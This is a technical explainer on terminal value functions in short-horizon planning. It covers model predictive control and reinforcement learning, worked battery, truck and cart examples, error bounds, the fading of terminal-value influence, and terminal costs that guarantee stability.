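# Terminal value functions in short-horizon planning: what they decide and how they fail

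## What is a terminal value function, and why does a short-horizon planner need one?

A terminal value function assigns a number to the state where a simulated plan stops, estimating how well things will go from there. Planners for robots, chemical plants, chess programs and, more recently, language-model agents face futures too long to simulate in full, so they simulate a few steps, score the endpoint, and use that score in place of the rest. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) traces the idea to the optimal control and operations research of the 1960s and 1970s. Chemical engineers used it in the same period under the name model predictive control (MPC), and computer scientists working on search and game playing developed related ideas independently.

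### The parts of a planning problem

Suppose a house has a 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery that only its roof panels can charge. It is three in the afternoon, the battery is full, and clouds have moved in for the rest of the day. The house uses 1 kWh every hour. Grid electricity costs 22 cents per kWh until four o'clock, 20 cents from four to five, and 50 cents from five to six.

The *state* is everything that affects what comes next, which here is the battery's charge and the time of day. An *action* is a choice the planner can make, here whether to run the house from the battery or the grid for an hour. A *model* computes the next state from the current state and an action. The grid bill for one hour is the *stage cost*, and its negative is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "use the battery whenever it has any charge". The *horizon*, H, is the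 number of steps the planner simulates.

Most formulations also include a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Over one afternoon, the discount is small enough to ignore.

With these parts in hand, the planner's objective fits on one line. It looks for the actions that maximise

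r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second and so on, s_H is the endpoint, and V is the terminal value function. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, write the objective in this form. The factor γ^H is there because V measures the future as it looks from the endpoint, H steps away. Where chance plays a part, the planner maximises the expected value of the same sum.

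### The receding-horizon loop

Suppose the planner in the house has a horizon of two hours. At three o'clock it reads the state and lists the possible plans: use the battery in the first hour, use it in the second, or save its charge. Most real problems have far too many plans to list. The simplest remedy is random shooting, described in the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), in which the planner draws many action sequences at random, simulates each one, and keeps the best.

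After scoring the plans, the planner carries out the first action of the best one and discards the rest. An hour later it reads the new state, updates its forecasts, and plans again over a window that ends one hour later than before. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, and MPC is its control-engineering form, with an explicit model and constraints. The behaviour that results from repeated replanning is called the *closed loop*, and it can differ considerably from any single plan. In *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019), which applies the method to power networks, the later steps of a plan serve only to improve the choice of the first. The score given to the plan's endpoint likewise helps determine the first action, even though the system may never reach that endpoint.

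Control engineers usually describe this loop as minimising cost, while researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, describe it as maximising reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) converts one into the other by defining reward as negative cost, so the plan with the highest value also has the lowest cost. A glossary in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) matches the two fields' terms in the same way. The main terms correspond as follows.

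| Reinforcement learning | Control |
|---|---|
| Reward (high is good) | Stage cost (low is good) |
| Value function, V | Cost-to-go or cost function, often J |
| Terminal value | Terminal cost |
| Policy | Controller |
| Horizon H | Horizon N |

### Leaving the term out sets it to zero

The three plans for the battery cost the following amounts, in cents.

| Plan | Bill from three to five | Bill from five to six | Total |
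|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in the first hour | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Battery in the second hour | 22 | 50 | 72 |
| Keep it until five | 42 | 0 | 42 |

After six, the battery is empty under every plan, and the bills are the same from then on. A two-hour planner without a terminal term compares only the first column, so it empties the battery immediately, and the household pays 70 cents when it could have paid 42.

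A planner without a terminal value function still makes an assumption about the future, because leaving the term out gives every endpoint a value of zero. Sikchi and colleagues accordingly treat the plain fixed-horizon planner as the special case V = 0. In the house, this means assuming that a full battery at five o'clock is worth exactly as much as an empty one. According to *Dynamic Energy Management*, without a condition on the endpoint, the best plan for any energy store ends with it empty "except in pathological cases", because any energy left over could have reduced the cost of generation earlier. Operators usually require the store to end half full, or as full as it began, or they add a charge that depends on the final level.

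A terminal value of zero is still a common choice. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the quality of the terminal cost matters less as the horizon grows. A three-hour horizon would solve the household's problem, since the simulation would then include the expensive hour. But longer horizons take longer to optimise, and a controller on a moving vehicle has only a fraction of a second to plan.

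A terminal cost of zero can fail badly when the horizon is very short. In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated truck controller for 100 episodes on a three-lane highway with traffic that reacts to the truck. With a one-step horizon and a terminal cost of zero, 86% of episodes ended in a collision because the controller held its target speed until the gap to a slower vehicle had closed. With a learned terminal cost and the same horizon, there were no collisions. Adding a second step of lookahead, 0.4 seconds, also removed every collision with the terminal cost still at zero, so the most severe failure was limited to the shortest horizon. Driving quality still differed at three steps, where the average cost per step was 329 with the learned function and 830 without it. However, episodes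 varied so widely (standard deviations of 1,488 and 2,022) that this difference is much less certain than the difference in collisions.

In other problems, a few more steps would not help. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (Jordana, Kleff and colleagues, 2025), a simulated point had to travel around an obstacle to a target, with a stage cost that grew with its distance from the target. The point got stuck in a corner of the obstacle without a terminal value, but went around the obstacle with a learned one. To leave the corner, the point had to move away from the target for a while, which raised the stage cost, and a short simulation ends before the later reduction in stage cost makes up for this. The optimiser searches only near its current plan, which also makes getting stuck more likely, but it succeeded once it had the terminal value.

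### Only differences between endpoints count

Adding the same constant c to the value of every endpoint doesn't change the chosen action, because every plan of length H gains the same amount, γ^H c, and the ranking of plans stays the same. The control paper *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) adds a constant to the terminal cost for mathematical convenience and subtracts it afterwards, which leaves the control problem unchanged. In the battery example, the bill for everything after six o'clock is such a constant, so the planner can choose what to do at three without knowing it.

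A terminal value function can be far off about future reward and still produce the same decisions as the correct values, provided it is off by the same amount at every endpoint. Even a small error can lead to a worse decision if it affects one endpoint but not a competing one. Zero also has no special status as a neutral value, because a planner that values every endpoint at 1,000 makes the same decisions as one that values every endpoint at zero.

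Adding a constant c to every terminal value can change which plan scores highest if the plans differ in length. If one plan stops after two steps and another after five, the first gains γ²c and the second γ⁵c, which differ whenever the discount factor γ is below 1. A plan that reaches a true end, such as checkmate or a finished task, has no future left to estimate and may gain nothing, so the constant can change whether the planner chooses to finish or carry on.

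### Why the right function makes one step enough

There is an ideal terminal value function, and dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions in sequence, defines it. The *optimal value function*, V*, gives for each state the best total future reward attainable from it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states the underlying principle informally: the tail of an optimal sequence of decisions is itself optimal for the problem that remains. Written out, this is the Bellman equation,

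V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V*(s′) ]

where s′ is the state to which action a leads. The best total from here equals one reward plus the discounted best total from the next state, for the best choice of action.

A planner with a horizon of one picks the action that maximises r(s, a) + γ V(s′). If V equals V*, this is the expression in the brackets, and its maximum over actions is V*(s), the best return achievable from s. The action that attains this maximum is therefore the first move of an optimal course. The planner repeats the calculation in each new state, so its closed-loop behaviour is optimal.

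For a longer horizon, we can replace V*(s′) inside the brackets with its own Bellman equation. The expression then contains two rewards and γ² V*(s″), where s″ is the state one step after s′. After H − 1 such replacements, the expression is the planner's full objective. So when the terminal value is V*, the result is the same for any horizon. According to Hamze and colleagues, the planner and V* must use the same discount factor, and the exact result does not cover constraints that continue to apply beyond the horizon. The model must also be correct.

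The battery example shows this. Let X be the bill for everything after six. At three o'clock, a one-hour planner with the correct terminal costs compares 0 + (70 + X) for using the battery with 22 + (20 + X) for keeping it. Keeping it is cheaper by 28, so the planner does that, even though its simulation stops two hours before the full benefit arrives.

Planners look ahead because we can't compute V* for a real machine in real traffic. The simulated steps make up for some of the error in the terminal value function, and theorems bound how much the remaining error can worsen the planner's performance. Bertsekas points out that a planner with many steps of lookahead is equivalent to a one-step planner with a better terminal value function, which the remaining steps compute.

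### The value of a policy is something else

Many terminal value functions in practice approximate a different quantity: the value of a policy, V^π, which is the total future reward from a state if the policy π chooses every action from there on. It satisfies a Bellman equation of its own, without the maximum:

V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ V^π(s′)

V* is the value of acting as well as possible after the endpoint, and V^π is the value of following a particular rule, which may be a poor one. Suppose the rule is "use the battery whenever it holds anything". A full battery at four o'clock then saves only 20 cents, because the rule spends the charge immediately and the house still has to buy electricity at the peak. A one-hour planner that scores endpoints by this rule compares a cost of 0 + (70 + X) cents for using the battery at three with 22 + (50 + X) cents for keeping it charged. The first is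 lower, so the planner uses the battery. This decision is wrong even though the numbers accurately forecast what would happen under the rule, because the planner doesn't have to follow that rule after four o'clock.

With a two-hour horizon, the same values would have given the right answer. Even a single step of planning against V^π generally helps. Vernade and colleagues describe it as policy improvement, one half of a classical algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it until the policy is optimal.

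The simplest way to estimate V^π is to simulate the policy onward from the endpoint and add up the rewards, which is called rollout. Hamze and colleagues tried this on their truck, using a simple car-following rule as the policy. At a horizon of one, ten extra simulated steps cut collisions from 86% to 39%, compared with zero for the learned function. Twenty extra steps did no better, at 43%. They attributed rollout's worse results to both the rule and the simulated traffic, in which other vehicles never changed lanes, so the experiment does not isolate the gap between V^π and V*. They chose a training method for the learned function that aims at V*, because a value tied to one policy would have biased the planner towards that policy's behaviour.

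### The forms the function takes

Control engineers often use a quadratic function of the state as the terminal cost, which rises with distance from a target. If the system has linear dynamics and quadratic stage costs, the optimal cost-to-go is exactly sᵀPs, where the matrix P solves the Riccati equation, as Vernade and colleagues recount. For a nonlinear machine that should hold steady at one operating point, Reiter and colleagues describe a straightforward choice, which is to approximate the dynamics near that point with a linear model and use the resulting quadratic cost. The linear model may be wrong far from that point, which would make the terminal cost wrong there too.

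In reinforcement learning, the terminal value function is usually a *critic*, a neural network trained to predict future reward from a description of the state. The truck's network, for example, takes fourteen numbers as input, including the truck's speed, its lane and the gaps to its neighbours.

A traditional chess program's evaluation function adds up material, counting a queen as about nine pawns and a rook as five, and adjusts the total for factors such as king safety. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go in 2017, uses a neural network instead. Bertsekas considers its architecture very similar to that of MPC, since it looks ahead a limited number of moves and uses a position evaluator where MPC uses a terminal cost. The main difference is that AlphaZero plans against an opponent.

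When a language model plans, the state may be a partly finished chain of reasoning, and the action may be the next step in that chain. The score then comes either from the model's own rating of how promising the chain looks or from a *process reward model*, a second model trained to give such ratings.

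## How much of the next action does the terminal value decide?

A terminal value function changes the next action only if it changes which plan scores highest. Its influence therefore depends on how much weight the endpoint has in a plan's total score, and on whether plans with different first actions end in different states. Discounting reduces the endpoint's weight, usually slowly. But in many control problems, plans with different first actions end in nearly the same state, so the terminal value can lose almost all its influence within ten steps.

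### A worst-case bound

Suppose the model is exact and the terminal value function V is off by at most ε in every state. Let V₁ be the function we get by looking one step ahead and scoring the result with V:

V₁(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

V₁ is closer to V* than V is. The reward r(s, a) is exact, so each action's score is off by at most γε, and the largest score is also off by at most γε. Repeating the step gives V₂, which is off by at most γ²ε, and so on.

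The steps of a simulation after the first only improve the terminal value, so a planner with horizon H picks the action that maximises r(s, a) + γ V_(H−1)(s′), where V_(H−1) is V improved H − 1 times. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor write the rule this way in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019).

Each action's score is then within γ^H ε of its true value. At worst, the planner overrates a poor action by γ^H ε and underrates the best one by the same amount, so a single decision loses at most 2γ^H ε. It can lose that much again at every later step, and the discounted total is at most

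2γ^H ε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γ^H ε / (1 − γ)

For H = 1, this bound cannot be improved in general, because there are problems of every size in which the loss equals it (Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues, *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, 2018). If the model is inexact, the bound has another term that grows with the horizon.

At γ = 0.99, a three-step horizon leaves 97% of the error, because 0.99³ = 0.970. Halving it takes 69 steps.

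| Discount factor γ | Error left at H = 3 | Error left at H = 10 | Steps needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 99% | 693 |

Dividing by 1 − γ also makes the bound large. At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, it is 194ε. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, so the bound is useful only when ε is below about 0.52, roughly half the largest reward for a single step.

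We can tighten the bound a little by adding to V the constant that minimizes ε, since adding a constant changes no decision. After that shift, 2ε is the gap between the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate.

### A choice between two endpoints

The bound describes the worst case, and most decisions are less sensitive to errors in the terminal value. Suppose γ = 0.99, H = 3, and the planner is choosing between two plans. Plan A earns 5 within the horizon and ends in a state with a true value of 40. Plan B earns 3 and ends in a state with a true value of 50.

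- Plan A: 5 + 0.970 × 40 = 43.8
- Plan B: 3 + 0.970 × 50 = 51.5

B leads by about 7.7. With a terminal value of zero, A would lead by 2, so the terminal value decides the action here.

The planner switches to A only if errors in the terminal values raise A's endpoint relative to B's by more than 7.7 / 0.970, or about 7.9. Overvaluing A's endpoint by 4 (10%) and undervaluing B's by 4 (8%) is enough, since the scores become 47.7 for A and 47.6 for B. If A's first step rules out B, the planner loses 7.7, close to the single-decision limit of 2γ^H ε = 7.8.

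### Why some papers give a smaller bound

Several papers divide by 1 − γ^H instead of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, this lowers the bound from 194ε to 65ε. The smaller bound is correct for a planner that carries out all H steps before replanning. It relies on V only once every H steps, so its losses follow the series 1 + γ^H + γ^(2H) + …, which appears in the derivation in *Model Predictive Actor-Critic* (2021). In their proof, Sikchi and colleagues explicitly assume, for simplicity, that the policy acts for H steps without replanning.

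A receding-horizon planner carries out one action at a time and can make a new mistake at every step, so its loss can exceed the smaller bound. Suppose, for example, that each step offers a reward of 1.9, which the planner can take or skip without affecting later rewards. At γ = 0.99, the true value of every state is 190. Let V be 1 too high when the planner has just skipped one reward and taken the next, and 1 too low after any other pair of choices.

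A two-step planner scores skipping the first reward and taking the second at 0.99 × 1.9 + 0.98 = 2.86, leaving out the true value of 190 that all its plans share. It scores taking both at 1.9 + 1.88 − 0.98 = 2.80, and the other two plans lower. It therefore chooses the first plan and skips. At the next step the comparison is the same, so it skips again. It never collects anything and loses 190, which is more than the smaller bound of 98.5 but within the larger bound of 196. A planner that carried out both steps of each plan would miss one reward in every two and lose about 95.

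Lowrey and colleagues state the smaller bound for a planner that replans after every action, but this example contradicts it. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) repeats Sikchi and colleagues' formula but omits the condition on execution. For receding-horizon planning, the correct denominator is 1 − γ. Repeated postponement of this kind can also make a planner wait forever.

### Why the influence often fades much faster

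All of these bounds allow for V being too high at the end of one plan and too low at the end of its rival. If plans A and B could reach the same state before the horizon with little loss, V would add the same amount to both, and its errors would cancel.

Suppose a cart stands at position 0 on a track. The penalty at each step is the square of the cart's distance from 0 plus the square of the distance it moves, with no discounting, so the best policy is to stay put. Now suppose an absurd terminal condition requires every plan to end at position 100.

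With a horizon of ten, the optimal plan keeps the cart near 0 for most of the steps and covers most of the distance at the end. Its first move is only 0.015, and its last four positions are 5.6, 14.6, 38.2 and 100. Each intermediate position is a third of the sum of its two neighbours, so going back from the end, each is about 38% of the next. The planner replans after every move, and the required endpoint is again ten steps away, so the cart never makes the large final moves. It settles at the following positions.

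| Horizon | Position where the cart settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

The terminal condition is equally wrong in every row, but its effect disappears because the cart can reach any position quickly, so a plan can delay the trip to the endpoint until late. Delaying it also reduces the total penalty, since every step away from 0 is penalized.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021) turn this reasoning into a theorem in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*. They assume that the controller can steer the system from any state to any other within d steps (controllability). They also assume that the costs are strongly convex, meaning that their upward curvature never falls below some positive minimum, and that this curvature has an upper limit. Under these assumptions, if the required endpoint of a p-step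 plan moves by some distance, the state at step h moves by at most C λ^(p−h) times that distance, where C is a constant and λ is below 1.

In the proof, every d-th state is a free choice, because the controller can reach any state in d steps. The cost links each choice only to the ones just before and after it, so a change at the end has to pass back through every choice in between. At each one, the stage cost reduces the change by holding the state near its lowest-cost position.

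The rate λ depends on d and on a ratio, call it q, between the curvature of the cost of a d-step manoeuvre and the minimum curvature of the control cost:

λ = [ 1 − 2 / (√(1 + 2q) + 1) ]^(1/(2d−1))

For q = 4 and d = 1, λ is 0.5. If d rises to 3 with the same ratio, λ is 0.87, and the bound takes five steps to halve. The constant C is 16 in both cases, so with d = 3 the theorem guarantees no reduction until the end of the horizon is 20 steps away. The terminal value's actual influence can fade sooner. For a long enough horizon, the controller's extra cost over a run, compared with perfect foresight, also shrinks in proportion to λ^H. These results apply only when forecasts within the horizon are exact and there are no limits on states or actions.

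### Rates for nonlinear systems

*Horizon-Uniform Sensitivity and Decay of Terminal Reward Perturbations in Discrete-Time Pontryagin Systems* (Huang and Song, 2026) studies nonlinear systems near a steady state, again without discounting. It shows that, with a horizon of H steps, changing the slope of the terminal reward changes the first action by at most a constant times e^(−αH), for any α below a rate g set by the system. In a two-dimensional example, g is 0.587, and the decay rates measured in simulation were between 0.5871 and 0.5873. Ignoring the constant, this rate leaves 17% of the influence at three steps and 0.3% at ten, while a discount factor of 0.99 would leave 97% and 90%.

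For linear dynamics with quadratic costs, the effect of an error in the terminal reward's curvature on the first action fades twice as fast, at e^(−2gH). The optimal plan brings the state close to its target by the horizon, so the wrong curvature has little effect there. The remaining effect shrinks again as it propagates back to the first action. In simulation, the decay rate was 1.172, against a predicted 1.173.

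The theorem applies only near the steady state and assumes smooth functions and actions that do not reach their limits. It also requires that a trajectory moving away from the steady state not automatically satisfy the terminal condition. In the example, this requirement fails when the terminal reward rises steeply enough with distance from the steady state. A bad enough terminal cost can also make a system unstable.

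Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2020), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, analyse the whole closed loop in continuous time. For a quadratic terminal cost, including a cost of zero, the leading part of the control error is proportional to the error in the cost matrix and falls exponentially with the horizon. They assume that feedback can stabilise the system, that any motion that does not affect the stage cost dies out by itself, and that the system starts near its target. Their estimate does not cover the very short intervals between replans that many robots use.

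Earlier work reached similar conclusions under other conditions. According to Huang and Song, Na and Anitescu proved exponential decay in 2020 for nonlinear problems near a locally optimal plan, assuming controllability, bounded derivatives and costs that curve upwards around the plan. Shin and Zavala later related such curvature conditions to controllability and observability, which roughly means that every part of the state affects the costs.

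In *Diffusing-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, Shin and Zavala (2020) derive the decay from the constraints rather than from curvature, which linear costs lack. They also tested the idea on a model of a heating and cooling plant, using real data and time steps that grew longer further into the future. Computing time fell by a factor of about a hundred, and the closed-loop cost rose by 3%. The experiment tested coarse planning of the far future rather than a wrong terminal value, but each does little harm only when distant details have little effect on the current action.

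### When shallow planning loses little

Reinforcement learning researchers have asked a related question about problems with a finite number of states. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a problem that limit the loss when a planner with an accurate model looks less far ahead than it should. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of such a problem. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their bounds, in which shallow planning means using a lower discount factor, γ, in place of the full one, Γ. The loss is at most

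(δ/2) κ (Γ − γ) / [ (1 − Γ)(1 − Γ(1 − δ/2)) ]

Here κ is the largest difference in optimal value between any two states, calculated with the lower discount factor. δ measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, from 0 for no effect to 2 for completely different outcomes. If either is zero, shallow planning loses nothing, because the future is equally good from every state or the planner cannot influence it.

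Between those extremes, κ matters more. With Γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 9κ at δ = 2 and 8.3κ at δ = 0.2. A similar quantity limits the harm from using a terminal value of zero at a fixed horizon. The error of a zero function varies between states exactly as much as V* does, so a terminal value is hardly needed when all states have similar values.

The measure δ covers only one step, so it misses the recovery that makes the cart insensitive to its terminal condition. Any deterministic system in which two actions lead to different states has δ = 2, even if the next action can undo the difference.

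### Where the influence persists

When a decisive reward lies just beyond the horizon, the terminal value determines the next action, as it did in the household battery example with the peak hour. Extending the horizon then reduces the terminal value's influence abruptly, at the point where the simulation first includes the step with that reward.

The decay also fails when the stage cost does not depend on the state. If the cost penalizes only the cart's movement, and not its distance from 0, the optimal plan divides the trip to 100 into H equal steps. The first move is then 100/H, which shrinks slowly as the horizon grows. The cart keeps moving toward 100 each time it replans, so a longer horizon slows its approach to the wrong place but does not prevent it. Stored goods, savings and battery charge can behave this way when holding them costs nothing.

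Irreversible choices violate the assumption of controllability. Once a planner has sold a machine or driven past the only exit, no later action can bring it to the state it would have reached by choosing otherwise, so the endpoints differ at any horizon. The comparison between plans A and B then applies in full. Unless the simulated rewards decide the choice, only discounting reduces the effect of a wrong terminal value, and at γ = 0.99 halving that effect takes 69 steps.

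When a system has several good resting states, the terminal value can have little effect on its actions near each one and still determine which one it goes to. Suppose a robot must go to one of two charging stations, which cost 10 and 40 to reach, and waiting at either is free. If V is wrongly set 35 higher at the distant station, the robot goes there, because 35 exceeds the extra travel cost of 30. Without discounting, the robot makes the same choice at every horizon long enough to include both trips, since additional steps cost nothing at either station. The results of Huang and Song and of Kunisch and Pfeiffer do not cover this choice because they describe behaviour near a single steady state.

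## When does a wrong terminal cost make a system unstable?

A controlled system is unstable when its state moves away from the target instead of settling there. A wrong terminal cost can cause this by assigning bad endpoints too low a cost, so that the planner does too little to keep the state near the target. It can also rank endpoints so badly that each new plan leads further from the target. For a simple enough system, we can calculate exactly how wrong the terminal cost has to be to cause instability.

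### A state that doubles at every step

Let the state be a single number x with a target of 0. Without control, x doubles at each step, and the action u adds to it, so the next state is

x⁺ = 2x + u

The stage cost is x² + u², the terminal cost is p·x², and there is no discounting. *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers* (Grüne and Rantzer, 2007) uses the same system and stage cost as an example.

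With a horizon of one, the planner chooses the u that minimises x² + u² + p(2x + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −2px/(1 + p), and therefore

x⁺ = 2x/(1 + p)

Each time the planner replans, it multiplies the state by 2/(1 + p). If p is below 1, this factor is above 1 and the state diverges. If p is above 1, the state converges to the target. At p = 1, the planner applies effort forever to hold the state where it started. At p = 0, it does nothing, because effort is penalized immediately and its benefits appear only after the horizon.

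We find the correct p by substituting the minimum into the Bellman equation, which gives p = 1 + 4p/(1 + p), or p² − 4p − 1 = 0. The positive solution is p = 2 + √5, about 4.236, and with it the state shrinks by a factor of 0.382 at each step. So the terminal cost can fall to about a quarter of its correct value before the system becomes unstable.

Adding a step to the horizon has the same effect as replacing p with 1 + 4p/(1 + p). Repeating this replacement from a terminal cost of zero gives the following factors.

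| Horizon, with zero terminal cost | Equivalent p at horizon one | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.385 |

The system is stable with a horizon of three or more, and almost optimal with a horizon of five. A one-step planner with p = 3 chooses the same actions as a three-step planner with no terminal cost. Hamze and colleagues therefore treat the terminal cost, rather than the horizon length, as the main design choice in their truck controller.

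### Too low is worse than too high

If the state shrinks by a factor a at each step, the action is −(2 − a)x, and the total cost over the whole run is

x² · [1 + (2 − a)²] / (1 − a²)

| p | Factor per step | Total cost | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | infinite | |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 6.78x² | 60% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 5x² | 18% |
| 4.236 | 0.382 | 4.236x² | 0% |
| 10 | 0.182 | 4.45x² | 5% |
| infinite | 0 | 5x² | 18% |

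An infinitely high terminal cost does no more harm than p = 2, a little under half the correct value. Setting p too low by 3 gives a total cost of 11.1x², compared with 4.34x² when it is too high by 3.

When p is too high, the planner applies more control than it needs to. At worst, it brings the state to zero in one step, for a total cost of 5x². When p is too low, the state decays too slowly or grows, and the total cost has no upper bound.

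*Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne, 2021) shows that a suitable terminal cost can allow a shorter horizon, but one that is too large makes the closed loop perform worse. Some control methods recommend a high terminal cost, which seems safe, but the paper points out that several of them do not analyze the harm to performance and robustness.

In some systems, a terminal cost that is too high everywhere can even cause instability. Suppose a vehicle has position y and speed v, and each push u adds to its speed but first moves it the same distance the other way:

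y⁺ = y + v − u
v⁺ = v + u

Let the stage cost be y² + v² + u², the terminal cost p(y² + v²), and the horizon one step. When p is very large, the planner chooses u = y/2 to minimise y² + v² at the next step. Position and speed then both become y/2 + v. They stay equal after that, and each step multiplies them by 1.5.

To stop the vehicle, the planner would have to push backwards, but this moves the vehicle further from the target for one step, and the terminal cost penalises that too heavily. The system diverges for every positive p, even when p is large enough for the terminal cost to exceed the true cost-to-go in every state. The terminal cost has the wrong shape because it is the same whether the vehicle is moving towards the target or away from it, while the true cost-to-go is higher when the vehicle is moving away.

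### Terminal costs that guarantee stability

Control engineers usually prevent instability by choosing a terminal cost that some action can always lower by at least the stage cost. Such a function is a control Lyapunov function. In symbols, if F is the terminal cost and ℓ the stage cost, then for each state x there must be an action u with

F(x⁺) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u)

This is often possible only near the target, so the planner also gets a *terminal set*, a region around the target where every plan must end. *Constrained model predictive control* (Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) is the standard survey of this approach. *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions* (Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) states the usual assumptions. There must be a rule for choosing actions that keeps the state inside the terminal set, respects all limits on states and actions, and lowers F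 by at least the stage cost at every step. The planner never has to use this rule.

The proof compares two successive plans. Suppose the best plan now costs J and ends at a state z in the terminal set. The planner carries out the first action and pays the stage cost ℓ₀. At the next step, it could follow the rest of the old plan and then take one more action, chosen by the rule, from z to z⁺. That plan costs

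J − ℓ₀ + [ ℓ(z) + F(z⁺) − F(z) ]

where ℓ(z) is the stage cost of the extra action. The bracket is zero or negative, because the rule lowers F by at least the stage cost. The extended plan therefore costs at most J − ℓ₀, and the new best plan can't cost more than that.

So the planner's optimal cost falls at every step by at least the stage cost just incurred. Since the optimal cost cannot be negative, the stage costs over the whole run add up to at most the first plan's cost. In the doubling system with p = 10, for example, the first plan's cost is 4.64x² and the run's total is 4.45x². Because the total is finite, the stage costs shrink to zero, and if the stage cost is zero only at the target, the state converges to it. The extended plan also stays within every limit, so the planner always has at least one feasible plan, a property called recursive feasibility.

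For the doubling system, the condition on F becomes 1 + 4p/(1 + p) ≤ p, which holds only when p is at least 4.236. The system is stable for every p above 1, so the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The vehicle's terminal cost fails the condition for every p, because when position and speed both equal z, every action raises y² + v² from 2z² to at least 4.5z².

A terminal cost that satisfies the condition is never below the true cost-to-go. Grüne and Rantzer proved that when the plans end in the region where the condition holds, the closed loop's extra cost is at most the largest gap between the terminal cost and the true cost-to-go.

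When actions are limited, a terminal set can leave a planner with no feasible plan from a state that could still be brought back to zero. Suppose the action in the doubling system must lie between −1 and 1. Some sequence of actions can then bring the state back to zero from any |x| below 1. The optimal rule, u = −1.618x, stays within the limit only when |x| is at most 0.618, so we can use that range as the terminal set. A one-step planner then has a feasible plan only if |x| is at most 0.809, so it has none from 0.9. A three-step planner can start from any |x| up to 0.952.

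A suitable terminal cost can also be hard to find. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021), in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, analyse a simpler option, which uses the cost of an M-step rollout under any controller known to stabilise the system near the target. In the doubling system, the rule u = −1.5x halves the state at each step. Simulating it for one step gives p = 3.25, which is enough for stability, and three steps give 4.27, which satisfies the full condition. Köhler and Allgöwer prove that the closed loop is stable if the horizon is long enough, and the required horizon is usually much shorter than without the rollout. Their method doesn't need a terminal set, but it still needs a stabilising controller.

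### Stability without a terminal cost

Zero terminal cost works in the doubling system from a horizon of three, even though zero is never a control Lyapunov function here. Grüne and Rantzer explain such cases with *relaxed dynamic programming*. Let V_N(x) be the cost of the best N-step plan from x with no terminal cost. They require it to fall at each step by only a fraction α of the stage cost:

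V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_N(x) − α ℓ(x, u)

If α is above zero, the state converges for the same reason as before. Summing the inequality over the whole run gives a total cost of at most V_N(x)/α. With no terminal cost, V_N(x) is at most the infinite-horizon optimum, so the total is also at most 1/α times that optimum.

In the doubling system with a horizon of three, the best plan costs 4x². The first action halves the state, which cuts the best plan's cost to a quarter, a fall of 3x². The stage cost is x² + (1.5x)² = 3.25x², so α, the fall divided by the stage cost, is 3/3.25 = 0.923. With a horizon of two, the first action leaves the state unchanged, so the cost doesn't fall and α is 0. With a horizon of four, α is 0.991.

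These values guarantee a total cost within 8.3% of the optimum at a horizon of three, and within 0.9% at four. The actual total cost exceeds the optimum by 2.3% and 0.05%, respectively.

For most real systems we can't calculate V_N in every state, so Grüne and Rantzer derive α from a simpler quantity. Suppose that the best plan of any length up to N costs at most c + 1 times its first stage cost, and that the best two-step plan costs at most c + 1 times the best one-step plan. Then the inequality holds with

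α = 1 − c^N / (c + 1)^(N−2)

A small c means that the planner can bring the system to its target at a low cost relative to its current cost. For the doubling system, Grüne and Rantzer use c = 8/3. They derive it from a control sequence that doesn't bring the state to zero, but the exact costs satisfy the condition with c = 2, so the horizons in their table are valid, though longer than the method requires.

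| Allowed excess cost | Horizon from Grüne and Rantzer (c = 8/3) | Horizon with c = 2 | Horizon actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 10% | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| 1% | 23 | 17 | 4 |

Later work narrowed this gap. Köhler and colleagues, building on work by Grüne and others, give a formula that uses a separate cost bound for each plan length. With the exact costs of the doubling system, the formula guarantees stability for horizons of six or more. That is still twice the necessary horizon, because the guarantee must hold even for the worst system with the same cost bounds.

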